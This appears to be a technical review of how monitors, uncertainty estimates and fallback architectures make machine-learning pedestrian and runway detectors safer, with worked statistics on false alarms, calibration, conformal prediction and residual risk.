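Fraunhofer IESE's *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 1)* reports tests of SafeML on pictures of traffic signs and people. Corrupted pictures were much further from the training data than ordinary test pictures by every distance measure used. The corruptions were artificial effects such as noise, blur and snow, so the experiments provide little evidence about unfamiliar objects in clear pictures.

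Farhad and colleagues replace SafeML's yes-or-no verdict with a continuous estimate of the central model's error rate. They mix ordinary and corrupted images in different proportions, measure the distance and the error rate for each mixture, and fit a curve. A car's uncertainty limit could then be stricter near a school. The estimate depends on the corruptions the developers chose, and it applies to the whole batch, so it can't show which frame is dangerous.

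### Why most alarms are false

Suppose 1 per cent of frames are anomalous, and a detector catches 95 per cent of them while raising false alarms on 5 per cent of ordinary frames. Out of 10,000 frames, 100 are anomalous and cause 95 alarms. The other 9,900 cause 495 false alarms. Only 95 of the 590 alarms, about 16 per cent, are real.

At 30 frames a second, this detector would produce about 1.5 false alarms a second. To make half the alarms real, developers would have to reduce the false alarm rate from 5 per cent to just under 1 per cent. If only 1 frame in 100,000 were anomalous, about one in 5,000 of the original detector's alarms would be real. A detector advertised as "95 per cent accurate" can therefore raise too many false alarms for drivers to tolerate.

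The usual remedy is to wait for several alarms. The table shows three such rules applied to the braking car at 50 km/h and ten frames a second, on the assumption that the detector's errors are independent from frame to frame.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Average time between false alarms | Anomalies caught at the first opportunity | Extra delay | Distance travelled meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
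| Any single frame | 2 seconds | 95% | none | 0 m |
| 2 frames in a row | 42 seconds | 90% | 0.1 s | 1.4 m |
| 3 frames in a row | 14 minutes | 86% | 0.2 s | 2.8 m |
| 4 of the last 5 frames | over an hour | 98% | 0.3–0.4 s | 4.2–5.6 m |

The last rule is best at separating real alarms from false ones, but it is the slowest. When the car starts braking 21 metres from a person, it has only about 4 metres to spare. Waiting for this rule before braking would use up that whole margin, so the detector would have to start checking the person from further away.

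Assuming that false alarms in successive frames are independent is also optimistic, because low sun can cause them for as long as the car drives towards it. Waiting for three alarms in a row therefore filters out isolated false alarms but not persistent ones. Suppose 5 per cent of ordinary frames still cause false alarms, but each false alarm has an 80 per cent chance of being followed by another. Then 3.2 per cent of ordinary frames would be at least the third false alarm in a row, compared with 0.0125 per cent if false alarms were independent.

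Kaakai and Raffi argue that the central model's persistent errors are the dangerous ones, because designers should already have ensured that no single wrong output can cause an accident. They propose monitoring over three timescales: the current frame, the recent past (to catch a value that keeps swinging up and down) and the near future (to catch a trend towards a limit). They had tested only the monitors for the current frame.

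### The SMIRK safety case

In SMIRK, an anomaly detector can reject a pedestrian detector's results. A radar first finds an object that the car would hit within four seconds, and the pedestrian detector then examines the camera image. If it draws a box, the anomaly detector, an autoencoder, checks the contents, and a set of rules rejects impossible cases such as a flying pedestrian. The car brakes only if the object passes every check.

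Borg and colleagues added the autoencoder to prevent "ghost braking", in which the car brakes for something harmless. They judged that a driver can still brake for a person the system has missed, but can do almost nothing about sudden unwanted braking. The autoencoder can therefore only veto braking. It would not help the man with the cardboard, because it checks boxes the system has already drawn, and the system draws no box around a person it misses.

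The developers used pictures of simulated people and simple shapes, with different figures in each dataset. They trained the pedestrian detector on two men and a woman in casual or business clothes. The internal test data contained another man and woman, with cones and spheres as the strange objects. A separate team then tested the system on verification data with a businesswoman, a child, a male construction worker, cubes and pyramids. These are the results for objects within 80 metres:

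| Dataset | Pictures | False boxes without the autoencoder | False boxes with it | Missed people without it | Missed people with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal test | 105,588 | 444 | 13 | 173 | 193 |
| Verification | 158,066 | 330 | 23 | 210 | 2,972 |

On the internal test data, the autoencoder removed 431 false boxes and 20 correct ones. On the verification data, it removed 307 false boxes and 2,762 correct ones, or about nine correct boxes for every false one. The construction worker, a figure the pedestrian detector had not been trained on, accounted for 2,546 of the correct boxes removed. The detector itself had missed him only 54 times in more than 67,000 pictures.

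With the autoencoder, the system met its main requirements. False boxes fell to 0.015 per cent of the pictures, below the 0.1 per cent limit that the pedestrian detector had failed to meet alone. Misses within 50 metres rose from 0.18 to 3.2 per cent but stayed below the 7 per cent limit.

Another requirement is that in 99 per cent of five-frame sequences, the system misses a person at most once. The autoencoder raised the share of sequences with two or more misses from 0.13 to 2.3 per cent. Borg and colleagues count this as a pass because they compare it with a limit of 3 per cent, but the requirement as written allows only 1 per cent.

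After a single rejection by the autoencoder, SMIRK treats an object as an anomaly for the rest of the encounter, instead of waiting for several alarms. If the autoencoder wrongly rejected a person in 3 per cent of frames, independently each time, the chance of at least one rejection in a second would be 26 per cent. The developers switched the autoencoder off for objects closer than 10 metres, where its results were unreliable, probably because the training data had few close-up pictures.

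In tests of the whole system, the car braked in all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian and avoided a collision in 23. It never braked for the shapes in the other 13. By the zero-failure formula, 25 successes show only that the system fails to brake in less than about 11 per cent of cases, even if the scenarios were a random sample of its ODD. The simulation also had perfect weather and no other traffic, so SMIRK is more useful as a worked example of a safety case than as evidence about real cars.

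### Benchmarks on changed conditions

Dario and colleagues designed their 2026 experiment to compare all three kinds of monitor on the same task. The ODD monitor checks the aircraft's position and angles. The out-of-distribution detector measures four properties of each picture: brightness, saturation, the amount of edges, and entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are). It raises an alarm if any property is extreme compared with the training pictures. If each property's limits exclude 1 per cent of ordinary pictures, the four together will cause alarms on up to 4 per cent. The error detector uses boxes around the runway network's internal values.

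The test set has 2,212 pictures of 79 runways that do not appear in the training data. Fifteen altered versions of each picture add another 33,180. The alterations are added brightness, two kinds of blur, fog and noise, each at three strengths.

Scoring depends on whether the runway network was right about each picture. Of the three measures, safety gain covers the wrong answers that a monitor stops, residual hazard covers the wrong answers it lets through, and availability cost covers the correct answers it rejects. These are more useful to an assessor than the share of unusual pictures a monitor finds. For example, an alarm about Valentin's eagle would count as a success in an ordinary out-of-distribution test, but here it would add to the availability cost if the network had found the runway.

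The new runways are a realistic change, but the fog and blur are artificial. Dario and colleagues left out the dataset's real footage because they had trained the network only on synthetic pictures. The experiment therefore doesn't test the change from synthetic pictures to a real camera, which could be larger than any of the 15 alterations.

Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet (2022), in *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing*, judge three monitors by their effect on a whole system. After a failure, their drone looks for a safe place to land while the monitors check its learned parts. They found this monitored landing much safer than simply opening a parachute. For the braking car, the equivalent would be to count collisions with and without the anomaly detector.

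### Specifying a detector for unknown targets

Developers can easily set a maximum false alarm rate for a learned anomaly detector, because they have plenty of ordinary pictures to test it on and can use the same statistics as for the pedestrian detector. It is harder to specify which anomalies the detector must catch, because nobody can list them in advance.

SMIRK must reject false detections that do "not resemble the training data". The autoencoder rejected all four types of shape in the two test datasets, which appeared in thousands of pictures. However, the sample size for judging how it handles new types of object is only four. The shapes, which include cones and cubes, were a convenient choice rather than a random sample of everything a car might meet. Even with a random sample of four types, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the share of types the autoencoder fails to reject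 would be 53 per cent.

Valentin avoids a list of anomalies by redefining in-distribution inputs. An input is in-distribution if a correct answer exists, the model's estimate of its own error can be trusted, and retrained versions of the model give similar answers. The picture with the eagle is therefore acceptable as long as the retrained models agree about the runway, but a picture of a cat is not acceptable because it has no correct runway position.

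Developers can use this to detect anomalies by training several models with different random starting points or designs and raising an alarm when their outputs disagree. For the braking car, they could train five pedestrian detectors and raise an alarm if only two draw a box around the man with the cardboard.

All five models might miss the man carrying cardboard. Valentin gives the example of simple linear models, which can agree with each other far outside their training data and all be wrong. The proposed remedy is to make the models as different as possible, for instance by building them from different kinds of layers, though Valentin presents the benefit as a conjecture. All five would also have been trained on the same pictures, none of which showed a person carrying cardboard. This conflicts with a principle that Kaakai and Raffi report from French industry, that a monitor should not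 share a dangerous cause of failure with the model it monitors.

Valentin also requires developers to build the detector without labelled anomalies, because they could tune it to those examples and learn little about others. They may use labelled anomalies afterwards for testing. SMIRK's threshold does not clearly meet this condition. The developers set it so that the autoencoder rejects roughly as many pictures as there are outliers in their validation data. The threshold therefore depends on how many outliers they chose to include, and real roads will have a different share.

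Other tests withhold some data from training. Valentin suggests removing every training picture with a certain combination of features, retraining the model, and testing it on the missing combination. For the car, developers could remove all pictures of light rain under street lighting but keep pictures that show only one of the two conditions. If the retrained pedestrian detector does badly on the removed pictures, the anomaly detector should flag them.

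The carmaker could do the same with objects. It could film actors carrying ladders, umbrellas, mattresses and sheets of cardboard, and leave each type out in turn while it sets the threshold. If the pedestrian detector missed 59 types and the anomaly detector caught them all, the upper limit on the share of such types that the anomaly detector fails to catch would be 5 per cent. That limit would hold only for objects like those on the list, so people who did not help to develop the detector should write the list.

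## Uncertainty modules: attaching an error estimate to each output

An uncertainty module attaches to each output an estimate of how likely it is to be wrong. Braking logic can often make better use of this number than of an anomaly detector's yes-or-no answer. For example, it might brake at once for a bounding box that is 2 per cent likely to be wrong, but wait one more frame if the figure is 40 per cent (both illustrative). In *Safe AI*, Rueß and Burton (2022) suggest that an emergency braking system could hold confidence levels for the position and movement of every relevant object, for whether it has identified each one correctly, and for whether any of them is a "ghost".

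Developers first have to decide which error the estimate describes. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) defines uncertainty as the probability of one specific failure mode, such as naming the wrong traffic sign. A pedestrian detector has at least two failure modes, drawing a false box and missing a person. Missing a person is more dangerous and also harder to handle, because there is no box to attach an estimate to.

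### Why a confidence score is not a probability

The pedestrian detector already gives each box a score between 0 and 1. Its last layer calculates a raw number z and converts it to a score s = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), so z = 2 gives 0.88 and z = 4 gives 0.98. During training, the algorithm raises z for correct boxes, which can keep reducing the training loss even after the detector gets every training picture right. The scores then rise without the detector getting better on new pictures. Kläs (2018) gives the same warning about any uncertainty estimate derived from the data used to build the model, in *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning*.

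A detector is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. In the example of *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of object detection under changed conditions, predictions with a score of 0.8 should be correct about 80 per cent of the time. Nobody can check this for a single box, which is either right or wrong, so developers sort the boxes into groups by score. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between score and accuracy, weighted by the size of each group:

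ECE = Σ (n_b/N) × |accuracy_b − average score_b|

Here n_b is the number of boxes in group b and N is the total. These are illustrative results for 1,000 boxes:

| Score | Boxes | Average score | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 600 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 300 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 100 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.08, so the scores are too high by 8 percentage points on average.

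A low ECE is weak evidence by itself. The German engineering company IABG points out that a calibration curve changes with the number of groups and where developers divide them, and so does the ECE. Because 790 of the 1,000 boxes in the table are correct, a module that gave every box a score of 0.79 would have an ECE of zero, but its scores would not help the braking logic distinguish reliable boxes from doubtful ones. Missed people do not affect the ECE, because the calculation includes only boxes.

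Developers can often correct overconfident scores with temperature scaling, which divides z by a constant chosen on pictures kept out of training. Dividing by 2, for example, lowers a score of 0.98 to 0.88. The order of the boxes stays the same. However, the correction depends on the pictures in service resembling those used to choose the constant, and *Generalization Under Scrutiny* warns that calibration often breaks down when the pictures differ.

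Calibration breaks down more in some detectors than in others. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) compares several detectors in different weather and at night. Detectors from the YOLO family kept a low ECE throughout. The ECE of Faster R-CNN, which finds objects in two stages, rose from 0.20 in clear weather to 0.28 in rain. Another detector's ECE rose from 0.44 in clear weather to 0.58 at night, which is so high that its scores have almost no meaning as probabilities.

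Even a well-calibrated detector can become poorly calibrated in unfamiliar conditions. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) used almost 22,000 road pictures to train a separate model that turns the outputs of a YOLO detector into probabilities. On other pictures from the same collection, the expected calibration error (ECE) of these probabilities was only about 0.1 percentage points. On a different collection, taken in fog, 17 per cent of the boxes given a probability of about 9 per cent were real objects. A rule that discarded boxes below 10 per cent would therefore have removed more real objects than the developers expected.

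### Three sources of uncertainty

To correct such errors, developers need to know where they come from. Kläs describes a classification, developed with Vollmer, that separates three sources:

- Model fit: the model is only an approximation, so it makes some errors even on good pictures of the kind it was built for.
- Data quality: rain, darkness or a dirty lens makes the input worse and adds further errors.
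- Scope compliance: somebody may be using the model outside the conditions for which its developers built and tested it.

Each source belongs mainly to a different layer of the component. Model fit is a property of the central model, and developers measure it with the tests they already run on that model. Data quality here means the quality of the picture in service, which depends on the camera and the image preparation. To estimate its effect, developers need test pictures with a record of how much rain or blur each contains, so the data specification must require them. The ODD defines the scope, and the anomaly detector or a simple limit check tests for departures from it.

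The three sources of uncertainty add up. For illustration, suppose a detector misses 0.5 per cent of people in good pictures and 3 per cent in rain, and there is a 1 per cent chance that the car is outside its ODD. Nobody can test the detector on everything outside the ODD, so *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) assumes that it always fails there. In rain, the total is then 0.99 × 3 + 1, or about 4 per cent. Model fit contributes 0.5 points, data quality 2.5 and scope compliance about 1. Retraining the detector could reduce the first two, but only better control over where people use the car would reduce the third.

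A component can also end up outside its scope because its surroundings change. Kläs reports that Germany introduced, changed or withdrew more than 40 traffic signs in 2017, so a sign detector tested in 2016 would have been out of scope the next year even in a car that never left Germany.

The classification also gives a reason to separate the uncertainty module from the central model. Information about a picture's resolution does not help a network recognise the object in it, so training tends to remove that information. But errors are more likely when the resolution is low, and an uncertainty module with its own inputs can take this into account.

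### Ensembles and Bayesian approximations

The oldest designs get their estimate from the central model itself. An ensemble is a group of separately trained networks, like the five pedestrian detectors whose disagreement could raise an alarm. Developers can use the average score as the output and the spread as a sign of uncertainty. Here are five illustrative networks looking at two places in a picture:

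| | Scores of the five networks | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Man carrying cardboard | 0.9, 0.8, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.42 |
| Blurred shape at dusk | 0.45, 0.45, 0.42, 0.40, 0.38 | 0.42 |

The averages are the same, but for different reasons. The networks give different outputs for the man because the training set has too few pictures of people with large objects. This is epistemic uncertainty, and adding such pictures would reduce it. For the shape at dusk, the networks all give similar, uncertain outputs because the image itself is ambiguous. More training pictures would not help with this aleatoric uncertainty, which developers can reduce only by changing the input, for instance with a better camera.

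A Bayesian neural network replaces each fixed weight with a probability distribution over possible weights. Calculating these distributions exactly would take far too long for a large network, so developers approximate them. In one approximation, Monte Carlo dropout, they run a single network perhaps 20 times on each picture, switching off a different random selection of neurons each time. The spread of the results serves as the uncertainty estimate, as it does with an ensemble.

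Both designs take time. The large YOLO detector that Taylor and colleagues used needs 0.15 to 0.17 seconds per picture on a laptop's graphics processor. Running five such networks one after another would take about 0.8 seconds, and a car at 50 km/h travels 11 metres in that time. The braking car has only about 4 metres to spare, so it would need hardware that runs the networks in parallel.

The larger problem is that the spread has no fixed relation to the error rate. Taylor and colleagues cite an experiment by Timans and others in which each method drew margins around detected objects that were supposed to contain the true box 90 per cent of the time. The ensemble's margins did so only 21 per cent of the time, while those from conformal prediction, a method described below, did so 88 per cent of the time. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested ensembles and temperature scaling on satellite images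 with artificial cloud added at five strengths. Both left large calibration errors, and at the two highest strengths the ECE was worse with temperature scaling than with no correction. Satellite images are very different from street scenes, but these findings are consistent with the road results.

A certifier therefore can't accept an ensemble's spread as an error rate. The spread can be a useful input to a method that measures error rates on separate data, and developers can test it as an alarm the way they test an anomaly detector.

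### The uncertainty wrapper

The uncertainty wrapper, developed at the research institute Fraunhofer IESE, leaves the central model untouched and treats it as a black box. It sorts situations into groups and looks up how often the model was wrong in each. Groß and colleagues built one for a network that recognises German traffic signs:

1. They chose quality factors that could affect the result. There were nine: rain, darkness, haze, natural and artificial backlight, dirt on the sign, dirt on the lens, a steamed-up lens and motion blur.
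2. They used the training data to grow a decision tree up to eight levels deep. Each branch asks about one factor, such as whether the haze exceeds some level, and the tree looks for questions that best separate correct results from wrong ones.
3. They ran separate calibration data through the tree and cut it back until every final group, or leaf, held at least 200 cases.
4. For each leaf, they calculated an upper limit on the error rate with 99.9 per cent confidence.

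In service, the wrapper measures the factors, finds the matching leaf and attaches that leaf's limit to the output. A full wrapper also has a scope compliance model, which can check the car's location or use statistical distances between recent inputs and the training data, as Fraunhofer IESE's *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 2)* describes. Groß and colleagues left this model out because all their data was within scope.

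The limit depends heavily on how many cases a leaf holds. By the zero-failure formula, 200 independent cases without an error give an upper limit of 3.4 per cent at 99.9 per cent confidence. Getting below 0.72 per cent, the lowest limit in the study, takes about 960 such cases. Showing that the pedestrian detector meets its target of one miss in 10,000 would take about 69,000 in every leaf. A wrapper therefore needs far less data to show which situations are worse than others than to show that any of them is safe enough.

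The network was wrong in 7.9 per cent of the test pictures. Groß and colleagues took a majority vote over its answers for up to ten successive pictures of each sign, which reduced the average error rate to 5.6 per cent. They also supplied the wrapper with factors from the series, such as the share of earlier pictures that agreed with the vote. This extended wrapper could attach the 0.72 per cent limit to 66 per cent of cases. The original wrapper, which uses one picture at a time, gave its lowest limit to about half as many cases, and that limit was more than twice as high.

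In the study's tests, multiplying the error estimates for successive pictures as if the errors were independent made the estimates highly overconfident. The errors are not independent when, for example, a steamed-up lens affects every picture in a series. Taking the worst estimate in the series was safe but much too cautious. The extended wrapper showed no measurable overconfidence.

That result is encouraging, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers made the calibration pictures by applying 28 sets of artificial weather and lighting to each of 392 filmed signs. They appear to have calculated the limits as if every picture were an independent case. If a leaf's 200 pictures came from 20 series of ten, with a correlation of 0.5 within each series (an illustrative value), they would be equivalent to only about 36 independent cases, and the limit after no errors would be 17 per cent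 instead of 3.4. The test data came from the same generator of artificial conditions, so the study doesn't show whether the limits would hold in real rain.

The choice of factors matters as much as the statistics. *The SET Perceptual Factors Framework* (2025) offers a way to find them by tracing each one to its causes. Sunlight shining into the camera, for instance, causes glare, which saturates the picture and hides other vehicles. But the wrapper, like the ODD, cannot account for a factor it leaves out. If no factor describes what people carry, the tree could put the man with the cardboard in a leaf with a low error rate, even though the detector misses him. The limit for that leaf could still be correct, because it describes the average over everyone in the leaf.

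A decision tree also has hard boundaries, so a tiny increase in measured rain can move a picture into another leaf and make its error estimate jump. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) tries to soften these boundaries.

The wrapper appeals to certifiers mainly because people can read it. An assessor can follow each branch, ask why a factor is missing, count the cases in a leaf and repeat the calculation. The assessor can accept an error limit for each group of situations, at a stated confidence, provided that the calibration cases are independent and represent that group in service.

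### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction also treats the model as a black box, but it usually produces a range or set of answers instead of an error rate. For the braking car, developers could use it to find out how far they should distrust the estimated distance to a person:

1. They choose a score that measures how wrong an output is, here the number of metres by which the car overestimates the distance.
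2. They run the finished system on calibration cases that they did not use in training, and sort the scores.
3. They choose a target error rate α and take the score at position (1 − α)(n + 1), where n is the number of cases. With 999 cases and a target of 5 per cent, this is 0.95 × 1,000, so the threshold is the 950th smallest score.
4. In service, they allow for an error up to that threshold. If it is 1.8 metres and the car estimates that a person is 25 metres away, the braking logic should allow for 23.2 metres (illustrative figures).

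If the new case comes from the same source as the 999 calibration cases, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it is no larger than the 950th smallest calibration score is therefore at least 950 in 1,000. The French AI institute ANITI (2024) writes the result as P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α, which means that the set of answers C(X) contains the true answer Y with at least the chosen probability. The only statistical assumption is exchangeability, which means that shuffling the new case in among the calibration cases would not change the statistics. *PUNCC*, a paper on a software library for the method, states the same assumption.

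The guarantee holds even for a bad model, but the ranges are wider. Taylor and colleagues found an example when they repeated an experiment with SeqCRC, a published conformal method for object detection. Its official code put boxes in the wrong place when it processed pictures in batches. In a small test, the method stretched boxes by a factor of 4.7 with batches and 1.24 without. The published results, which probably contained the same fault, had a stretch factor of 4.5 and still met their error target. An assessor who checked only the guarantee would have missed the fault.

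Ranges around a box do not help with people who have no box. For missed objects, developers can use conformal risk control, which chooses how high a score a box needs before the system keeps it. If R is the average share of objects missed in n calibration pictures, the threshold must satisfy:

n/(n + 1) × R + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

The second term counts the next picture as one in which the detector misses everybody. For a target of 1 in 10,000, that term alone requires 9,999 calibration pictures, even if the detector misses nobody in them. Lowering the threshold also can't recover objects for which the detector never produces a box. These made up 11 to 18 per cent of objects in Taylor and colleagues' data, so no threshold could have brought the misses below that.

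The 9,999 pictures are fewer than the 30,000 test encounters in the zero-failure calculation, but they support a different guarantee. The conformal guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets that developers might have collected, and the set they did collect may give lower coverage. With 19 cases and a 5 per cent error target, the threshold is the largest score, and about one calibration set in ten gives a true coverage below 89 per cent. With 999 cases, the coverage is usually within 1.5 points of 95 per cent. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for safety-critical uses where data is scarce.

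A certifier can check the ranking and the arithmetic in minutes. Exchangeability is much harder to check because it depends on where the calibration images came from and where people will drive the car.

### Good on average, bad at night

Even when every assumption holds, the guarantee covers only the average over all frames. Suppose that 90 per cent of the car's frames come from daytime and 10 per cent from night, and that the ranges contain the true distance in 97 per cent of frames by day and 77 per cent by night (illustrative figures). The average is 0.9 × 97 + 0.1 × 77 = 95 per cent, which meets the guarantee. But someone who drives only at night faces an error rate of 23 per cent, more than four times the 5 per cent target, and night frames account for almost half of all errors.

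No refinement removes this limit completely. Kaur, Jordan and Alaa (2025) note in *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* that exact coverage for every input is impossible with finite data unless developers make assumptions about the data's distribution. They aim instead to improve coverage where a classifier is confident but wrong. *Predictive Semantic Safety* (2026), which uses conformal prediction to forecast where objects near a robot will move, states that its guarantee is not conditional on a particular scene.

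The differences between conditions can be large. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, tested a YOLO detector on a large set of American road pictures. It found 65 per cent of the people, including small and distant ones, both overall and on clear days. On rainy nights it found 58 per cent, and in fog at dawn or dusk it found 5 people out of 22. Herd and colleagues class the fog result mainly as a gap in the evidence. But if the 22 cases were independent, a 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 8 to 45 per cent, which is enough to show that the detector is worse in fog.

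Developers can calibrate separately for each condition. Taylor and colleagues did this, aiming to miss no more than 20 per cent of objects. A threshold they had set on clear days missed 28 to 36 per cent at night. Separate thresholds for the night pictures brought the misses back to the target but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per picture. In a second collection, of fog, rain, snow and sand, separate thresholds produced only 1.6 to 6.2. Braking logic could do little with 117 false boxes in every frame, and a 20 per cent miss rate is still 2,000 times the braking car's limit for missed people. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the car's limit applies to several frames in a row, but that difference is far too small to account for the gap.

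Separate calibration also needs enough cases in each condition, and the system has to recognise which condition it is in. Taylor and colleagues could not reliably identify fog from the camera alone. The uncertainty wrapper avoids very small groups by merging them, but this can again hide poor performance in a rare condition. With a minimum of 200 cases per leaf, the 22 people in fog would join a larger group, perhaps all people at dusk, and the limit for that group might look acceptable. An assessor should therefore ask for the results in each rare condition as well as in each leaf.

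### What guidance asks for, and what the estimate is worth

Guidance such as the National Academies report tends to call for an uncertainty estimate without specifying how good it must be. According to Kläs and colleagues, AMLAS, the York assurance method, requires sufficient monitoring of erroneous inputs and outputs, including the uncertainty of the model's results. They add that work on the machine learning development stages behind AMLAS still treats a suitable measure of confidence as an open challenge. A document from the German standards body DIN covers the sources of uncertainty in machine learning and how to calibrate estimates of it. The car maker and its assessor must still agree on what is sufficient.

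Kläs and colleagues show how an error estimate could contribute measurably to the safety case. In their example, a car must recognise stop signs, with at most a 0.2 per cent probability of missing one without a warning. The table shows how each piece of evidence changes the failure rate that developers can allow in testing, measured as an upper limit with 99.99 per cent confidence.

| Evidence included, each row added to those above | Allowed failure rate in testing |
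|---|---|
| Tests alone, with the car always within scope | 0.20% |
| A 0.05% chance that the car is out of scope | 0.15% |
| A module that flags at least 30% of the failures | 0.21% |
| A location check that catches about half of the out-of-scope cases | 0.25% |
| Wrong labels on 0.1% of the test pictures | 0.15% |

The 30 per cent comes from a hypothetical test in which the module flags 85 of 200 failures. That is 42.5 per cent, but the test supports a claim of only 30 per cent at this level of confidence. In the last row, one wrong label in 1,000 cancels everything gained from the module and the location check.

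Kläs and colleagues include the location check because developers can estimate how often it works. They recommend learned out-of-scope detectors as a last line of defence, but consider it questionable to include a figure in the argument for how often these work, since nobody has a representative sample of out-of-scope cases.

Their calculation leaves out the availability lost when a module flags correct outputs as doubtful. A module that flagged every output would pass easily, but the braking logic could never use the detector. The requirement on an uncertainty module must therefore also limit how often it flags correct outputs.

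## Combining the model, its monitors and a fallback in one system

An alarm from an anomaly detector or an uncertainty module protects people only if the rest of the car responds safely. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) summarises three architectures that ISO/IEC TR 5469 suggests for this. A supervisor can keep the AI's actions within safe limits, several learned models can feed a voter, or a backup without AI can take over when a monitor detects unsafe conditions. Designers can also combine these architectures.

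### Checking the output

In a doer/checker design, one part does the task and a simpler part checks the result. As an illustration, a pedestrian detector might draw a box 200 pixels high around an object that is 20 metres away according to the radar. With a camera focal length of 1,000 pixels, the object would be 4 metres tall. The checker, a hand-written rule, rejects any person taller than 2.5 metres, so the car does not brake. If the box were 85 pixels high, the calculated height would be 1.7 metres and the checker would pass the box to the braking logic.

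The checker needs a property that every correct output has and that ordinary code can test. It also needs its own source of information, here the radar, and a safe response to a rejected output. *SafeDSE* (2026), which lists safety patterns with the faults each one covers, adds that a hardware fault in the doer must not disable the checker and that, in the diverse version of the pattern, the checker must not reproduce a systematic fault in the doer.

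A checker of this kind cannot catch a wrong output that looks plausible, such as the empty list that the detector outputs when it misses the man with the cardboard. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report by the consultancy Adelard for the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), explains why this is hard to avoid. If a conventional program could work out the correct output for every input, designers would use it instead of the AI.

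Designers can sometimes avoid having to check whether an output is safe by making every possible output safe. Adelard gives the example of a physical stop that prevents a valve from opening too far. The carmaker could cap automatic braking at 3 m/s², so that braking for a false box would endanger the traffic behind less. But the car would then need about 35 metres to stop from 50 km/h, and the braking rule applies the brakes only 21 metres from the person.

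### Voting between channels

A voting design runs several complete channels and acts on the majority result. Suppose the car has a camera with the pedestrian detector, a thermal camera with its own learned detector, and a radar. When the man with the cardboard steps into the road, the camera channel detects nothing, but the other two detect an obstacle, so the voter triggers the brakes.

Before the voter compares the three channels, software has to work out which of their reports refer to the same object. The designers must also decide what the car does when one channel has shut down and the remaining two disagree. The voter has to be simple and very reliable, because its failure would make all three channels ineffective.

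*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) recommends at least three channels, each able to detect its own faults and stop its own output. The channels can differ in the kind of input they use and in their design, with a different type of model, training data and development team for each. The paper recommends three because safety engineers treat three or more simultaneous independent faults as safe and take no measures against them. However, if a person with a sheet of cardboard is missing from the training data of all three models, they can all fail at once.

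### Switching to a fallback

The Simplex design pairs a complex controller with a simple one that engineers can verify, and a monitor decides which of them is in charge. In aviation this is known as runtime assurance, and ASTM F3269-21 is the standard practice for it. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023), a conference talk, describes it as a way to "wrap" a learned function that engineers do not trust. A decision goes through these steps:

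1. The complex controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts every state the vehicle could reach before the next check, including the time needed to switch.
3. If the fallback could make the vehicle safe from all of those states, the command goes through.
4. If not, the fallback takes over at once.

The condition in step 3 is Reach(x, T) ⊆ R, where x is the current state, T is the time until the fallback could next take control, and R is the set of states from which the fallback works. The fallback must also keep the vehicle safe once in control. Rueß and Burton write this for emergency braking as EB(S) ⊆ S, meaning that braking from any state in the known safe set S must leave the car in S.

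This condition is the hardest to meet. Suppose the car's fallback ignores the camera and brakes on radar alone, and the radar reliably detects people only within an illustrative 15 metres. With a delay of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration of 7 m/s², the car can stop within 15 metres only if it is travelling at 47 km/h or less. At 50 km/h it needs 16.6 metres, and at 60 km/h about 23. If the monitor raises an alarm at 60 km/h and the car slows gently to 47 km/h at 2 m/s², it travels 26 metres before the fallback can guarantee a stop within the radar's range. The carmaker would have to lower the car's top speed, fit a better radar or choose a different fallback.

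Asking the driver to take over would not help because, as Rueß and Burton point out, emergency braking has to work faster than people can react.

Runtime assurance works best when the monitor can measure the danger without the learned function. The talk lists automatic ground collision avoidance as an existing example. Such a system can compare an aircraft's predicted path with a terrain map, without a neural network to find the ground. The pedestrian detector, in contrast, has to find the danger itself, and a monitor that tracks only speed and position cannot detect a person the detector missed. The talk also lists practical difficulties, including where to draw the boundary of the untrusted function and how to specify the monitor.

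Value overriding, a variant from the car industry, keeps the same controller but replaces a doubtful value with a safe one. For example, if the estimated distance to a person is too uncertain, the braking logic could assume the shortest plausible distance. According to the talk, some versions reduce the safety margin in low-risk situations to improve performance, which conflicts with the fail-safe principles of aviation rules. Value overriding also works only if a safe value exists. For an empty list of boxes, the only safe replacement is to assume that somebody might be anywhere, and then the car could not move.

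### Calculating the risk that remains

For a design with a monitor and a fallback, the basic calculation is:

r = e × m

Here e is the rate of dangerous errors by the central model, m is the share of those errors that the monitor misses, and r is the rate of errors that get through. Suppose, for illustration, that the detector misses 1 person in 1,000 and that the monitor missed 5 per cent of anomalies in tests. Then r seems to be 0.001 × 0.05, or 5 in 100,000.

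But the 5 per cent applies only to the anomalies that the testers chose, while m covers all the errors that the detector makes. Suppose half of these errors happen in fog and glare, which the testers included, and the monitor misses 5 per cent of them. The other half involve people carrying large objects, a case the testers left out, and the monitor misses 95 per cent. It then misses half of all the errors, so r is 5 in 10,000, ten times the first result.

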